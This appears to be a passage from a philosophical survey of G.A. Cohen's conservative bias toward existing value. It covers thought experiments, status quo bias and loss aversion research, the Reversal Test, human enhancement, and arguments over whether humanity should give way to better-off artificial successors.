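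O'Brien also considers a more serious rival explanation, that destruction is itself bad. On this view, we have no reason to favour existing things as such. The first history is worse because it contains a bad event, and a maximiser could count that event as bad and still maximise value. Mirrored Histories can't separate this view from a conservative bias, because either would lead us to subtract something for the one loss in the first history. If we have no preference once the surviving object is worth 80, someone who thinks destruction is bad will conclude that the destruction in the first history is 20 units bad.

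The two views differ on things that will exist only if we create them. For example, the earlier plan to replace a painting ten times passes if only the original painting gets extra weight, but fails if every destruction is bad.

Sandcastles raise a further problem for the second view. Nebel uses them as an example of valuable things that we have no reason to preserve for as long as possible. If every destruction subtracts 5 units of value, a child who builds a sandcastle worth 2 and leaves it to the tide has made the world worse by 3. A penalty proportional to the value of the thing destroyed avoids this result only if it is smaller than that value. With a multiplier above 2, the penalty would exceed the value of having the thing, and it would be better never to create anything that will one day perish. Anyone who thinks destruction is bad, even when it has natural causes, therefore has a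 reason to keep the multiplier below 2. This argument doesn't limit the multiplier for a bias toward things that exist whatever we do, because the sandcastle exists only if the child builds it.

O'Brien also says that a conservative's preferences might not be transitive. His distinction between things that exist now and things that will exist whatever we do suggests how this could happen. Suppose a sculptor has three options, and losing a statue that would exist on both of the options being compared counts for an extra 20 units.

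- Keep: carve a statue worth 100 and keep it.
- Swap: carve the same statue, then destroy it at once to make one worth 110.
- Other: carve a different statue worth 105 and keep it.

When the choice is between Keep and Swap, the first statue exists either way, so its loss counts and Keep is better by 100 to 90. When the choice is between Swap and Other, the first statue exists only if the sculptor chooses Swap, so its loss gets no extra weight and Swap is better by 110 to 105. But Other is better than Keep by 105 to 100, so each option is worse than one of the others.

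This is a problem for measurement because the threshold now depends on how we measure it. If we compare Keep directly with Swap, the second statue must be worth more than 120. If we instead compare each of them with Other and rank them by the results, it only needs to be worth more than 100, and the bias disappears. We would have to use direct comparisons throughout and explain why they are the right ones to use.

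### From single cases to a range

Even if Mirrored Histories isolates a real bias, that bias might be weak. Quigley accepts O'Brien's replies to the rival explanations, but strongly doubts that a preference between such abstract histories can explain the full strength of people's ordinary reluctance to replace things. If someone would give up a painting only for a gain of 20 units, but would sacrifice just 2 to avoid the loss in Mirrored Histories, then most of the 20 comes from something else, such as attachment. According to Quigley, O'Brien is well aware of this possibility and offers the case as a test of what conservative intuitions are and how strong they are.

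Cases are more informative when they suggest a small bias than when they suggest a large one. The things we tend to overlook, such as history, rarity and affection, usually favour the existing thing. When they do, *u* is positive and the gap we observe is an upper limit on the bias. A gap of 20 then means a bias of at most 20, and a gap of zero means no bias. This makes Nebel's example of a pleasant sensation convincing. Nearly everyone would give up the sensation for a slight improvement, so any bias must be smaller than that improvement.

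The result applies only to the thing we tested. We could have no bias toward one sensation and still have a bias toward a whole kind of sensation. Nebel, for example, suggests that losing the capacity for sexual pleasure would be regrettable in itself, even if people gained a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure. In some cases, the threshold even seems to be below the value of the existing thing. Quigley, adapting an example of Anca Gheaus's that Cohen discussed, imagines a painter who destroys one of her works to make a new one that she knows will be less valuable. If we see nothing wrong with that, either there is no bias in her case or the value of making something new outweighs it.

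Realistic cases can give a rough range for the strength of the bias. Sass thinks a very historic building should typically make way for a critical new hospital, which puts an upper limit on how much protection it deserves. At the lower end, a building that is merely 150 years old might not be worth keeping if a nice hotel could replace it, though it might be if a treaty had been signed there. He doubts that philosophers can give a much better estimate, and would often leave such decisions to local communities.

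Sass also admits that our judgements may be inconsistent with each other, that people in the same town may disagree substantially, and that the judgements may be false. Considering more cases can reveal the inconsistencies, but it can't show that a consistent set of judgements is correct. He replies that the maximiser has a similar problem, since we often have to rely on intuition to decide how valuable something is.

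A range that is good enough for buildings can be of little use for anything much more valuable. Suppose we judge that the threshold for replacing something worth 100 is between 110 and 130. The threshold for something worth 10,000 is then between 10,010 and 10,030 if the bias adds a fixed margin, but between 11,000 and 13,000 if it multiplies the value. No number of refusals can show that existing value has absolute priority, because a collector who turns down paintings worth 200, 1,000 and a million might still accept a more valuable one. A single justified acceptance, however, is enough to show that the bias has a limit.

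## What experiments on status quo bias can and cannot show

Thought experiments draw on the judgements of people who have reflected on unusual cases. Psychologists and economists have measured how strongly ordinary people favour whatever is already in place, a tendency they call status quo bias. Their studies provide the kind of numbers Cohen declined to give, several of them close to two. The studies also give his critics a reason to distrust his intuitions, because people seem to favour the status quo even when it has no merits.

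### Choices with and without a status quo

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, most of them studying for an MBA, a questionnaire about hypothetical decisions. In one, some students read that they had inherited a large sum of money from a great-uncle and had to choose between four investments. Others read that the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four, and that switching would cost almost nothing. In the first group, 32 per cent chose municipal bonds. In the second, 47 per cent chose the bonds if the great-uncle had already bought them, and 21 per cent if he had bought something else.

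Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results of six such decisions in two equations. Let *N* be the percentage of students who choose an option when there is no status quo. Then:

- Percentage who choose it when it is the status quo = 17 + 0.83*N*
- Percentage who choose it when another option is the status quo = 0.83*N*

Two equally popular options would therefore split about 59 to 41 in favour of whichever was already in place.

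The 17 is a percentage of people, so it does not measure how much value they would give up to keep the status quo. The equations would hold exactly if 17 per cent of students always kept the status quo, however poor it was, and the rest ignored it. They could also hold roughly if every student had a slight bias, which affected the choice only of those who were nearly indifferent. Nobody would then give up more than a little value to keep the status quo.

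Other answers suggest that most people's bias has a limit. When neither bid was the status quo, 86 per cent of students chose a bid of $115,000 over one of $125,000, and 72 per cent still did when $125,000 was the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found that the bias was weaker when people more strongly preferred one option.

One of their questions did measure value. Students imagined running a consulting firm that could move between an older building and a newer, more convenient one, with the new landlord paying the moving costs. Students who started in the older building would pay extra rent to move, averaging 10.1 per cent of the newer building's rent, while those who started in the newer one wanted a rent cut of 22.4 per cent of that same rent to leave. The newer building's advantage was worth more than twice as much to students who would lose it as to those who would gain it.

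People are slow to change in real life too, though they often have good reasons. Only about 3 per cent of Harvard's employees switched health plans each year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared the others with new employees of the same age to find out whether they stayed because they liked their plans. Among people aged 42 to 51, 43.1 per cent of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the old Blue Cross plan, against 22.7 per cent of recent enrollees. Some of the earlier enrollees may have stayed to keep their doctors. When Blue Cross added a cheaper plan that preserved the choice of doctor, 466 of its members moved to it in one year.

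Affection and loyalty are less likely to explain the results of a survey of Californian electricity customers described in *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006). One group had much more reliable service than the other. When researchers offered both groups six combinations of reliability and price, about 60 per cent of each group chose the combination they already had, and fewer than 6 per cent chose the one the other group had.

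The bias may vary with the type of decision. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the 1988 questions in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 Americans. They found strong evidence of the bias in decisions about budgets, investments and jobs, but not in a choice between car colours.

### Owning, selling and losing

People tend to ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) present it as an anomaly in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, because economists usually assume that people have stable preferences. In one of their earlier experiments, people who had just received a mug wanted about $7 to part with it, while people without one would pay only about $3. Bostrom and Ord describe another experiment in which students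 were randomly given either a mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate. About 90 per cent declined to swap, although roughly half the students should have received the gift they liked less.

Across many studies and kinds of goods, the average asking price is a little over three times the average offer. The gap is smaller for ordinary private goods than for public goods, and smaller among people with experience valuing the good in real markets. A conservative could take this as evidence that people resist treating some things as commodities. A sceptic could reply that the gap is a mistake people unlearn with practice.

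Owning a thing also seems to make people value it more. Białek, Gao and colleagues, in *Owning leads to valuing*, combined 26 samples totaling 3,024 participants and estimated the effect at 0.57 standard deviations. We can't convert this figure into a multiplier, because a standard deviation measures how much the answers vary, not how much the thing is worth.

Economists often explain the endowment effect by loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. For someone with a loss-aversion coefficient of 2, losing $100 matters as much as gaining $200, so they would accept a coin toss that could lose them $100 only if it could win them more than $200.

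*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average coefficient of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value is between 1.82 and 2.10. Other estimates vary much more widely. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists an influential estimate of 2.25 from 1992, one of 1.31 from 17 studies of financial lotteries, and two of 1.49 and 1.73 from 33 studies of how consumers choose brands. If we used these coefficients as multipliers, a replacement for something worth 100 would have to be worth at least 131 by the lowest estimate and at least 225 by the highest.

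The endowment effect and loss aversion may not be the same phenomenon. If owners ask high prices because selling feels like a loss, the most loss-averse people should have the largest gaps between asking prices and offers. Chapman, Dean and colleagues tested this in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (2023), using surveys of 4,000 American adults, who priced lottery tickets with real money at stake. They found the usual gap, but little evidence that it was related to loss aversion. They also cite studies that did find a link, including one with university students and one in Germany that used a physical object. The matter is unsettled, so we should not treat the mug prices and the coefficient as two measurements of one constant.

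### Why a ratio of two is not a multiplier of two

Most studies of the endowment effect concern who has a thing, not whether it continues to exist, so they don't test Cohen's bias. An owner who sells a mug, for example, doesn't destroy it. The things in these studies also have little or no final value. Nebel opens his 2015 paper with the Coca-Cola Company's replacement of its classic formula in 1985, which infuriated customers even though the new drink had done better in blind tastings. He doubts that Cohen's principle covers the old formula, unless it had become a valued part of American culture.

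Part of the gap may come from uncertainty, which Cohen's examples exclude. Chapman and colleagues discuss a theory that people are cautious when they are unsure what a thing is worth to them. Someone who thinks a mug is worth between $3 and $6 will refuse to sell it for less than $6 or to buy it for more than $3. Their selling price is then twice their buying price, even if they have no preference for existing things.

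The ratio in the office experiment compares two valuations of the difference between the offices, whereas a multiplier applies to the whole value of the existing one, so the ratio is much larger. On a scale where the newer building's rent is 100, students wanted 22.4 to leave it and would pay 10.1 to move into it, a ratio of 2.2. Samuelson and Zeckhauser take the midpoint, about 16, as the true difference between the buildings, so the status quo adds about 6 in either direction. If an office is worth roughly what it costs to rent, a bias of 6 is a multiplier of about 1.06.

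Loss aversion raises the same problem. In the standard model that Chapman and colleagues set out, people compare options feature by feature and give extra weight only to the features that get worse. Suppose an old college is worth 100, of which 60 comes from its teaching and 40 from its traditions, and the trustees have a coefficient of 2. The threshold depends on what they think they would lose:

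- If the new college would be at least as good in every respect, they would lose nothing, and it needs to be worth only more than 100.
- If its traditions would be worth 20 instead of 40, the loss of 20 counts as 40. The teaching must improve by more than 40, so the new college must be worth more than 120.
- If they regard closure as the loss of the whole college, the loss counts as 200, and the new college must be worth more than 200.

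The same coefficient of 2 can therefore correspond to a multiplier of 1, 1.2 or 2. The multiplier is 2 only if we describe the college as Cohen would, as a particular thing that is lost even if its successor has all its good features. An experiment with coin tosses gives us no reason to describe the closure that way.

Even if researchers solved all these problems and found that people require a new cathedral to be twice as good as the one it would replace, the experiments would not show whether this requirement is justified. The justified multiplier might be 2, it might be 1.2 with psychological bias accounting for the rest, or no bias toward the existing cathedral might be justified. The experiments compare what people choose with and without a status quo, and they would find a difference in all three cases.

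### The debunking argument

Some critics think the last possibility is the most likely. *Against Conservatism About Value* makes a debunking argument against Cohen, which attacks a belief by explaining why people would hold it even if it were false. People are known to favour the status quo, so we should expect them to balk at destroying the Tintoretto for a better painting whether or not its existence gives them any reason to keep it. Their reluctance is therefore poor evidence of such a reason. The post calls most debunking arguments too speculative but this one unusually specific, since Cohen's principle recommends exactly what status quo bias would make people do.

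Research by the psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall, which Nebel cites, suggests that people tend to regard existing things as good, and things that have existed longer as better. This tendency differs from Cohen's bias, because his collector agrees that the Picasso is better and still wants to keep the Tintoretto. But it could mislead anyone estimating the strength of Cohen's bias from cases, because overrating an old building raises the threshold for replacing it, just as overlooking part of its value does.

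The debunking argument depends on how indiscriminate the bias is. If people clung to everything that exists, their attachment to great paintings would be no evidence of the paintings' value. The findings on randomly assigned mugs and Californian electricity bills suggest that people do cling to things of no special value. But the effect did not replicate for car colours, which are about as clear a case of a worthless status quo as one could design. People also give up a pleasant sensation for a better one without hesitation. Because the intuition is strong for cathedrals and absent for sensations, it looks less like a general reflex.

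O'Brien's Mirrored Histories is also harder to debunk than Cohen's examples, because neither of the two endless histories is the status quo for the person comparing them. Loss aversion could still explain why the history that ends in a loss looks worse.

At most, the argument removes some of the evidence for Cohen's principle. It does not show that the principle is false. In their discussion of human enhancement, Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that opponents of change could accuse its supporters of a bias in favour of the new. A conservative might add that loyalty to existing things is usually sensible, and that people favour the status quo in trivial matters because they extend this loyalty too far.

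The argument is a stronger objection to estimates of how strong the bias toward existing value should be. Status quo bias makes people favor keeping what they have, so it inflates the thresholds they report, which is another reason to treat those thresholds as upper limits.

### The Reversal Test

Bostrom and Ord propose the Reversal Test as a way to detect the bias. It applies to people who think that both raising and lowering some quantity would make things worse. They should explain why its present level is better than the levels on either side. If they can't, we have reason to suspect them of status quo bias.

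The main example in Bostrom and Ord's "The Reversal Test" is a safe treatment that would make people more intelligent. Many people expect the consequences to be bad, but few of them would want to make everyone slightly less intelligent. Those who reject both changes must think that human intelligence is at a local optimum, where a small change either way would make things worse. Most quantities have few such points, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were at one.

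There are several good ways to pass the test. The metric system may be better than American units, for instance, but not worth the cost of switching. Cohen would need a different explanation, because his examples leave such costs out. Suppose the existing painting is worth 100 and the bias adds 20. Replacing it with a painting worth 99 would be a mistake, and so would replacing it with one worth 101. It is no coincidence that the existing painting is at a local optimum, because the extra 20 belongs to whichever painting exists. After a justified exchange, the optimum moves to the new painting. So the test doesn't refute Cohen, but he still has to show that existing things deserve the extra 20. Nor can the test be used to determine whether the right figure is 20 or 2.

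Cohen thought the test didn't apply to him, because Bostrom and Ord limit it to judgements about consequences and he was defending a way of treating valuable things, whatever the consequences. Nebel thinks this reply fails, because acting rightly can itself make an outcome better. Suppose two strangers are drowning, and you could save them only by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. Two deaths are worse than one, but the outcome in which you leave your mother the lifebuoy may be better overall, because you do what you should. If Cohen is right about how to treat valuable things, preserving them could improve outcomes in the same way.

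Bostrom and Ord offer a stronger version, the Double Reversal Test, for people who appeal to the downsides of change. In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, and doctors can offset it with a permanent boost to intelligence. Surely they should. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and people will become cleverer than they have ever been. Hardly anybody would add more poison to keep intelligence where it was. If we should let intelligence rise in this case, it seems we should also have been willing to raise it when there was no poison.

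The story can also put an upper limit on the strength of a conservative bias. If there were a reason to preserve people's current level of intelligence, it would be some reason to add the poison. Adding the poison would be absurd, so any such reason must be much weaker than the reasons against it. But some of those opposing reasons concern the wrong of poisoning people rather than the benefits of recovery. The people in the story also survive and improve, as All Souls did when it acquired plumbing, so Cohen could say that nothing valuable perishes.

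The test is less decisive about very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord admit in a note. A tiny increase and a tiny decrease would both make things worse only if the present level is almost exactly at a peak. A huge increase and a huge decrease could both make things worse if a peak lies anywhere in the wide range between them, which is much less of a coincidence.

### Whether favouring the status quo can be rational

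Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference. Nebel defines it more neutrally, as a disposition to prefer something because it is the status quo, and argues that the preference is sometimes fully rational.

He begins with subjective theories, on which all our reasons come from our own preferences. These theories are popular among economists, who also tend to regard status quo bias as irrational, and he thinks the two views are inconsistent. Subjectivists can criticise a preference that depends on ignorance, but experimenters find status quo bias in people who seem to know all the relevant facts. Subjectivists can't dismiss the bias as arbitrary either. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. If that is arbitrary because Tuesday's pain is just as bad, the reason comes from the pain and not from the man's preferences,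 so subjectivists can't appeal to it. They might object instead that status quo bias relies on an artificial category, but "what exists now" is no more artificial than "me", and people can rationally prefer what is better for them.

On an objective theory, reasons come from the things we choose between. The rationality of the bias then depends on whether existing value gives us a reason, as Cohen claimed it does. If it does, the same bias can be rational toward a cathedral and irrational toward the colour of a car. Nebel illustrates the claim with the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children. Job has reason to wish he had kept his first children, however good the new ones are.

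Nebel shows that calling an intuition "status quo bias" isn't yet an objection to it, because if Cohen's principle is true, a rational person would have that bias. He doesn't claim to have given a new argument for the principle. The debunking argument also remains partly intact, because a person who would be reluctant to replace the Tintoretto whether or not the principle is true can't use that reluctance to find out whether it is.

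A preference that reverses depending on what exists may still look contradictory, even if it never leads to a cycle of exchanges. Nebel borrows a solution from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who gave each starting point its own ranking. Someone who starts in a world with David ranks David above Eve, but would rank Eve above David if Eve existed instead. Since nobody starts from both worlds, nobody has to hold contradictory preferences at the same time.

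Nebel argues that a preference for being dominated is irrational because of what domination is like, wherever a person starts. He is answering the worry that letting rankings shift with the starting point might seem to justify resignation, since people who live under domination sometimes come to accept it, as the economist Amartya Sen observed. Nebel also discusses a milder example that bears on the strength of the bias. Erin fails as a dancer, becomes a painter and comes to prefer painting, then learns that she could succeed as a dancer after all. If she returned to dance, she might lose something of value, her idea of herself as a painter. That gives her a reason to go on painting, but Nebel thinks it may be so weak that her reasons to dance outweigh it.

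He ends by warning that even if existing value gives us a real reason, status quo bias may lead us to give that reason too much weight and to use Cohen's principle as a rationalisation. He thinks we should be especially careful when the status quo perpetuates injustice or harm, which in most cases matter more than preserving valuable things.

Experiments might help to estimate the excess. Researchers could randomly assign people a pen, which has no final value, and ask how much better a replacement must be. They could ask the same about a painting, stipulating in both cases that the old thing will be destroyed. Suppose people required an improvement of 10 per cent for the pen and 25 per cent for the painting. If the psychological bias is as strong for paintings as for pens, at most 15 percentage points of the painting's 25 could come from final value. Those 15 points would include any personal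 attachment to the painting and any of its history that people had failed to count.

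## Enhanced humans and far superior AI successors

In most of the cases so far, the replacement is only somewhat better than what it replaces. Cohen also applied his bias to human beings, where the possible improvements are much larger. He imagined a man who keeps replacing defective parts of his body, and even of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, and called the scene "ghastly". He also said he would not want genetic engineering to remove all of our bad features, such as envy. He guessed that this was partly because they belong to the package that makes human beings the particular creatures we cherish.

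### Whether the bias counts against enhancement

Pugh and colleagues develop these remarks into two arguments. The first is that human beings are a valuable kind of creature, so there is a reason to keep them as they are even if altered ones would be better. The second is that we are human beings ourselves, and our shared history gives us a further reason to preserve what we are. Opponents of enhancement often struggle to explain why we should protect traits that evolution produced blindly. Cohen's view avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require our traits to be special. If evolution had given us a different nature of equal value, we would have had the same reason to keep that one.

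Even so, Pugh and colleagues conclude that the bias doesn't support a general objection to enhancement. Cohen thought justice overrides the bias, and as an egalitarian he wanted to stop brute luck from determining how well people fare. Genes are a matter of luck, so justice might even require some enhancements.

Other enhancements preserve existing value. In one example, Edward takes a drug that extends his life by thirty years and stops his mind and body from deteriorating. In another, Charles takes a drug that reduces his pathological envy because it is straining his marriage, which he values far more. Danaher goes further in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, arguing that conservatives should prioritize such technologies because people may need them to maintain their present values.

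Many improvements also replace nothing. Average IQ scores have risen over several generations, and few people regret it. The slow pace doesn't explain why this is acceptable. An incongruous glass tower in the main quad would spoil All Souls even if it took decades to build, while electricians could wire the college discreetly in a week. Pugh and colleagues call a change "organic" if it keeps enough continuity with a thing's form, function and history, though they admit the idea is hard to define.

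The bias applies mainly to sudden and radical changes, because an organic change only has to be an improvement. One example of a radical change is ensuring that all babies are born female, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow described to discredit the case for enhancement. Pugh and colleagues think the bias can justify refusing such a change even if the outcome would be better, "but only within limits".

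### Whether a larger improvement destroys more

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond the human range. Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, examines Agar's argument and compares it with Cohen's. Agar uses the example of the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace human beings with "pod people" who have no emotions and care above all about converting everyone else. The pod people are satisfied with their lives, but Agar thinks it would still be a mistake for a person to become one, even knowing they would be glad of it afterwards.

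Agar expects radical cognitive enhancement to have a similar effect on relationships. If only one member of a couple undergoes it, that person will come to find their shared interests childish. If both do, their interests will probably diverge. Each might find a better relationship with a new partner, but Agar thinks that beforehand they have strong reason to refuse enhancement.

Davies doubts some of these predictions. A couple who love Bach might both move on to unimaginably complex music and still love music together, and even an unequally enhanced couple could enjoy food, sex and travel. He also thinks the argument depends on what a particular person values, not on what is typical of the species. For example, a young radical who fears growing up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father has a reason to resist that change, even though being a capitalist is not inhuman.

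His most important criticism is that Agar's worry arises only when an enhancement is powerful enough to change people's values, and an enhancement that powerful will probably bring great benefits. Those benefits may be large enough to outweigh the worry.

Agar could reply that radical enhancement also destroys more than moderate enhancement. Suppose a person's present way of life is worth 100 and the multiplier is 1.2, but it applies only to the part of that life the enhancement would destroy. The threshold is then 100 plus a fifth of the value destroyed.

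| Enhancement | Value destroyed | Threshold | Value of the new life | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 | 102 | 105 | Accept |
| Strong | 60 | 112 | 110 | Refuse |
| Radical | 100 | 120 | 115 | Refuse |
| Far more radical | 100 | 120 | 500 | Accept |

So a larger improvement can be harder to justify than a smaller one. This effect is limited, though, because the loss can't exceed the whole of the old way of life. Once an enhancement destroys all of it, the threshold stays at 120 and any further improvement counts in favour of the change.

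The loss might keep growing as the new life gets better. If it always equals a tenth of the new life's value, the enhancement is justified when *r* > 100 + 0.1*r*, or when *r* is above about 111. So a loss that grows without limit can still be outweighed. It would rule out every enhancement only if it grew at least as fast as the benefit, and it is hard to see what the extra losses would consist of once the old life has gone.

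Agar's argument may instead be about how to measure *r*. He distinguishes the practical rewards of an activity from the goods internal to it. A chess player with a radically enhanced brain might win more prizes but lose some of what makes chess worthwhile for human beings. If the new life is worth 500 by its own standards but only 90 by ours, and ours are the right ones, we should refuse it even without a bias toward existing value. Agar also denies that there is any objective standpoint for comparing human values with those of pod people. If he is right, *r* and *e* have no common scale, so the threshold is undefined.

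However, he doesn't think people should always keep their present values. He would not want a child to take a "Peter Pan" pill that stopped their values from maturing. He thinks growing up is "a bit tragic" but worth the loss, because adults reach a fairly stable set of interests. He fears endless enhancement would never reach such a point. Davies compares this to walking along an infinite beach that gets slightly better with every step. Someone who never stops will never enjoy the beach, but most people can pick a spot and sit down, even if the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

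### The case for artificial successors

Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that humanity should eventually make way for artificial creatures with better lives. He starts from the principle that we should not improve our own lives when future generations would lose far more than we gain, which most people accept when they think about climate change. The principle applies even though our choices affect who will be born, so the people who suffer from a warmer climate might never have existed without the policies that caused it.

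Shiller thinks that if we accept that principle, we should also accept a duty to greatly improve the lives of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. When a choice determines who will exist, it can't make any particular future person better or worse off. A duty not to harm the future must then be a duty not to choose the future with less well-being, which is hard to separate from a duty to choose the one with more. Most far-reaching policies will also do some harm in the distant future, so if only harms mattered, we could hardly justify any of them.

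Shiller then assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing and cruelty. Land, energy and effort are limited, and he argues that artificial creatures could use them to live better lives than we do. He concludes that once such creatures are possible, we should bring about our own extinction and leave our resources to them.

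He envisions a peaceful extinction, without force or suicide. He suggests that each generation could be smaller than the one before, with artificial descendants to keep the last humans company. He calls this "the good and decent thing" to do, but doesn't claim that anyone is obliged to do it.

Shiller answers several objections to replacing human beings with artificial creatures. If imperfection makes life richer, designers could give artificial creatures the ideal amount of it, which human beings would be remarkably lucky to have already. Enhancing human beings instead would probably be harder than starting afresh, and enhanced humans would still need food and space. If diversity matters, artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and a token number of human beings could remain.

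Shiller also acknowledges that a sceptic could treat the conclusion as proof that one of the premises is wrong, such as the premise that our value is replaceable. Cohen's bias supports a version of this reply, since it gives us a reason to keep humanity even if we accept that the successors would be better. Shiller regards attachment to our own species as understandable but compares it to favouritism toward one's own sex or race.

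Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* why the difference in value could be enormous. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they describe nine ways digital minds could qualify. For example, software is quick to copy, and digital minds need no housing or medicine. They could also run thousands of times faster than human brains, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

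Digital minds might also be capable of greater pleasure than humans. Evolution gave us hunger, boredom and tolerance, which limit how long we can enjoy anything. It may also have made our worst pains more intense than our greatest pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal can improve them nearly as much, so extreme pain had more reason to evolve than extreme pleasure did. Designers could build digital minds without these limits.

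Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise over replacing humanity, with super-beneficiaries getting 99.99 per cent of resources and humans getting 0.01 per cent. Advanced AI could create so much wealth that humans might still do very well on this share. The conservative bias therefore matters only if humanity and its successors can't both flourish, because only then do we have to choose between them.

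AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) replies that the compromise still shows whom utilitarians would choose if they had to. It also reports UC Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 per cent of people who work in AI are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior.

### Why every bounded bias gives way

If the value of what exists, *e*, is fixed, then every fixed margin and every multiplier sets a finite threshold. If *e* is 100, a multiplier of 50 sets the threshold at 5,000 and a margin of one million sets it at 1,000,100. Successors worth ten million exceed both thresholds.

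The bias also matters less as the replacement improves. With a multiplier of 1.2, an existing thing worth 100 always gets an extra weight of 20. If the replacement is worth 150, that is 40 per cent of the gain of 50. It falls to about 2 per cent of the gain if the replacement is worth 1,000, and about 0.002 per cent if it is worth a million. When the replacement is that much better, the conservative and the person with no bias will almost always agree.

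A defender could use a much higher multiplier for humanity than for paintings, but even a multiplier of 1,000 would not favor keeping humanity over successors 2,000 times as valuable. A finite multiplier can protect humanity in every case only if no possible successor is valuable enough to pass the threshold it sets.

Several replies to arguments for replacement appeal to our ties to other human beings. The blog post *why i am not a successionist* opposes replacement out of a preference for the author's own kind. The author would not sterilise or kill their relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. This shows that the preference outweighs ordinary improvements in a family, but not that it has no limit.

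In a later paper, *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016), Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu defend partiality toward humanity in more detail. They base it on the shared history in which human beings developed their most valuable abilities and produced science and art. They think we could permissibly save humanity instead of an objectively more valuable alien civilisation, "at least up to a point", so this partiality also has a limit. They add that partiality may be enough to justify refusing to replace human beings with superior "post-humans", because nobody is harmed by never coming into existence. This reason weakens the case for creating the successors but does not strengthen the bias.

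AI Frontiers recommends Eigenism, a theory on which we should care about others' well-being in proportion to how closely connected we are to them. If this means that an AI successor's well-being counts for a thousandth as much as a human's, the multiplier is 1,000, and successors with two thousand times as much well-being would still come out ahead. To prevent this however much well-being successors had, the weight would have to be zero or shrink as fast as their well-being grew.

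The weight could also rise over time. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people may become closer to the AI systems that advise and work alongside them than to human strangers on the other side of the world. If connection is what matters, some AI systems could eventually have a stronger claim to our concern than many humans.

### What the bias covers

If successors are only moderately better than humanity, the result can depend on what counts as existing value. Suppose that the people alive now are worth 1, that the human future is worth 1,000, and that the multiplier is 1.2. Humanity's total value is then 1,001, and there are two ways to work out the threshold:

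- If the bias covers only present people, the threshold is 1.2 × 1 + 1,000 = 1,001.2.
- If it also covers the human future, the threshold is 1.2 × (1 + 1,000) = 1,201.2.

Successors worth 1,100 pass only the first test. Those worth 10,000 pass both, so what the bias covers doesn't matter for them.

On the narrow reading, the bias adds only 0.2 to the threshold. Almost all of humanity's protection comes from the ordinary value of its future, which an unbiased person would also count. If the replacement is peaceful, as Shiller proposes, the people alive now will live out their lives in either case, so we can leave them out of the comparison. The narrow bias then adds nothing, and the two thresholds become 1,000 and 1,200.

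Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, describes a similar division among views about extinction. On "equivalence views", extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, for example because people die painfully or too soon. On "further-loss views", it is also bad because of what the world loses afterwards. The narrow bias fits an equivalence view, while the wide bias requires a further-loss view that gives the further loss extra weight because it is a loss of something that exists.

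The obvious objection to the wide reading is that people who haven't been born don't exist. Pugh and colleagues raise this problem for Cohen's remarks about human nature. O'Brien's version of the bias, which covers whatever will exist regardless of our choice, doesn't solve it, because future human beings will exist only if we don't replace humanity, just as the AI successors will exist only if we do.

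The narrow reading also has an odd consequence. Pugh and colleagues observe that Cohen's view seems to favour extending the lives of existing people over creating new generations. If a person could live for another century only by using resources that would otherwise support a child, the bias would count against the child, whether human or artificial. Someone who wants to protect humanity from AI successors presumably doesn't want the bias to count against human children.

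A better defence of the wide reading is that humanity already exists. Extinction could deprive it of a future, just as closure would deprive an old college of one. On this view, the 1,000 units get extra weight because they are the future of something that exists now, whether or not unborn people count as existing.

This defence depends on what humanity is. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that how we define humanity is connected to what we value about it, and that whether we should prevent extinction often depends on both. If humanity is a biological species, artificial successors would end it even if they kept our languages and read our books. If it is a long conversation about science, art and how to live, they might continue it.

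In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks why "us" could not include superintelligent AI systems. If it could, the arrival of AI successors might count as a change within humanity, which the bias would give us no reason to prevent. A long series of small changes could make it hard to say whether humanity had survived, and the losses from repeated replacement would depend on whether it had.

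We might also think that humanity's existence has final value apart from the well-being of future people, which would increase *e*. An extra 500 units, for example, would raise the wide threshold from 1,201.2 to 1,801.2. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo argues against adding such values. Even if he is wrong, the threshold stays finite as long as the added value is finite.

The bias might cover only part of the human future. Perhaps the continuation of existing languages, friendships and institutions belongs to something that exists now, while the happiness of people in a million years does not. If the bias covers *c* units in total, the threshold is 1,001 + 0.2*c*. To rule out successors worth 1,100, 0.2*c* must be at least 99, so *c* must be at least 495, about half of all the value humanity will ever have. Anyone who thinks that most of this value lies in the distant future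 and that the bias doesn't extend that far should accept the narrow threshold or something close to it.

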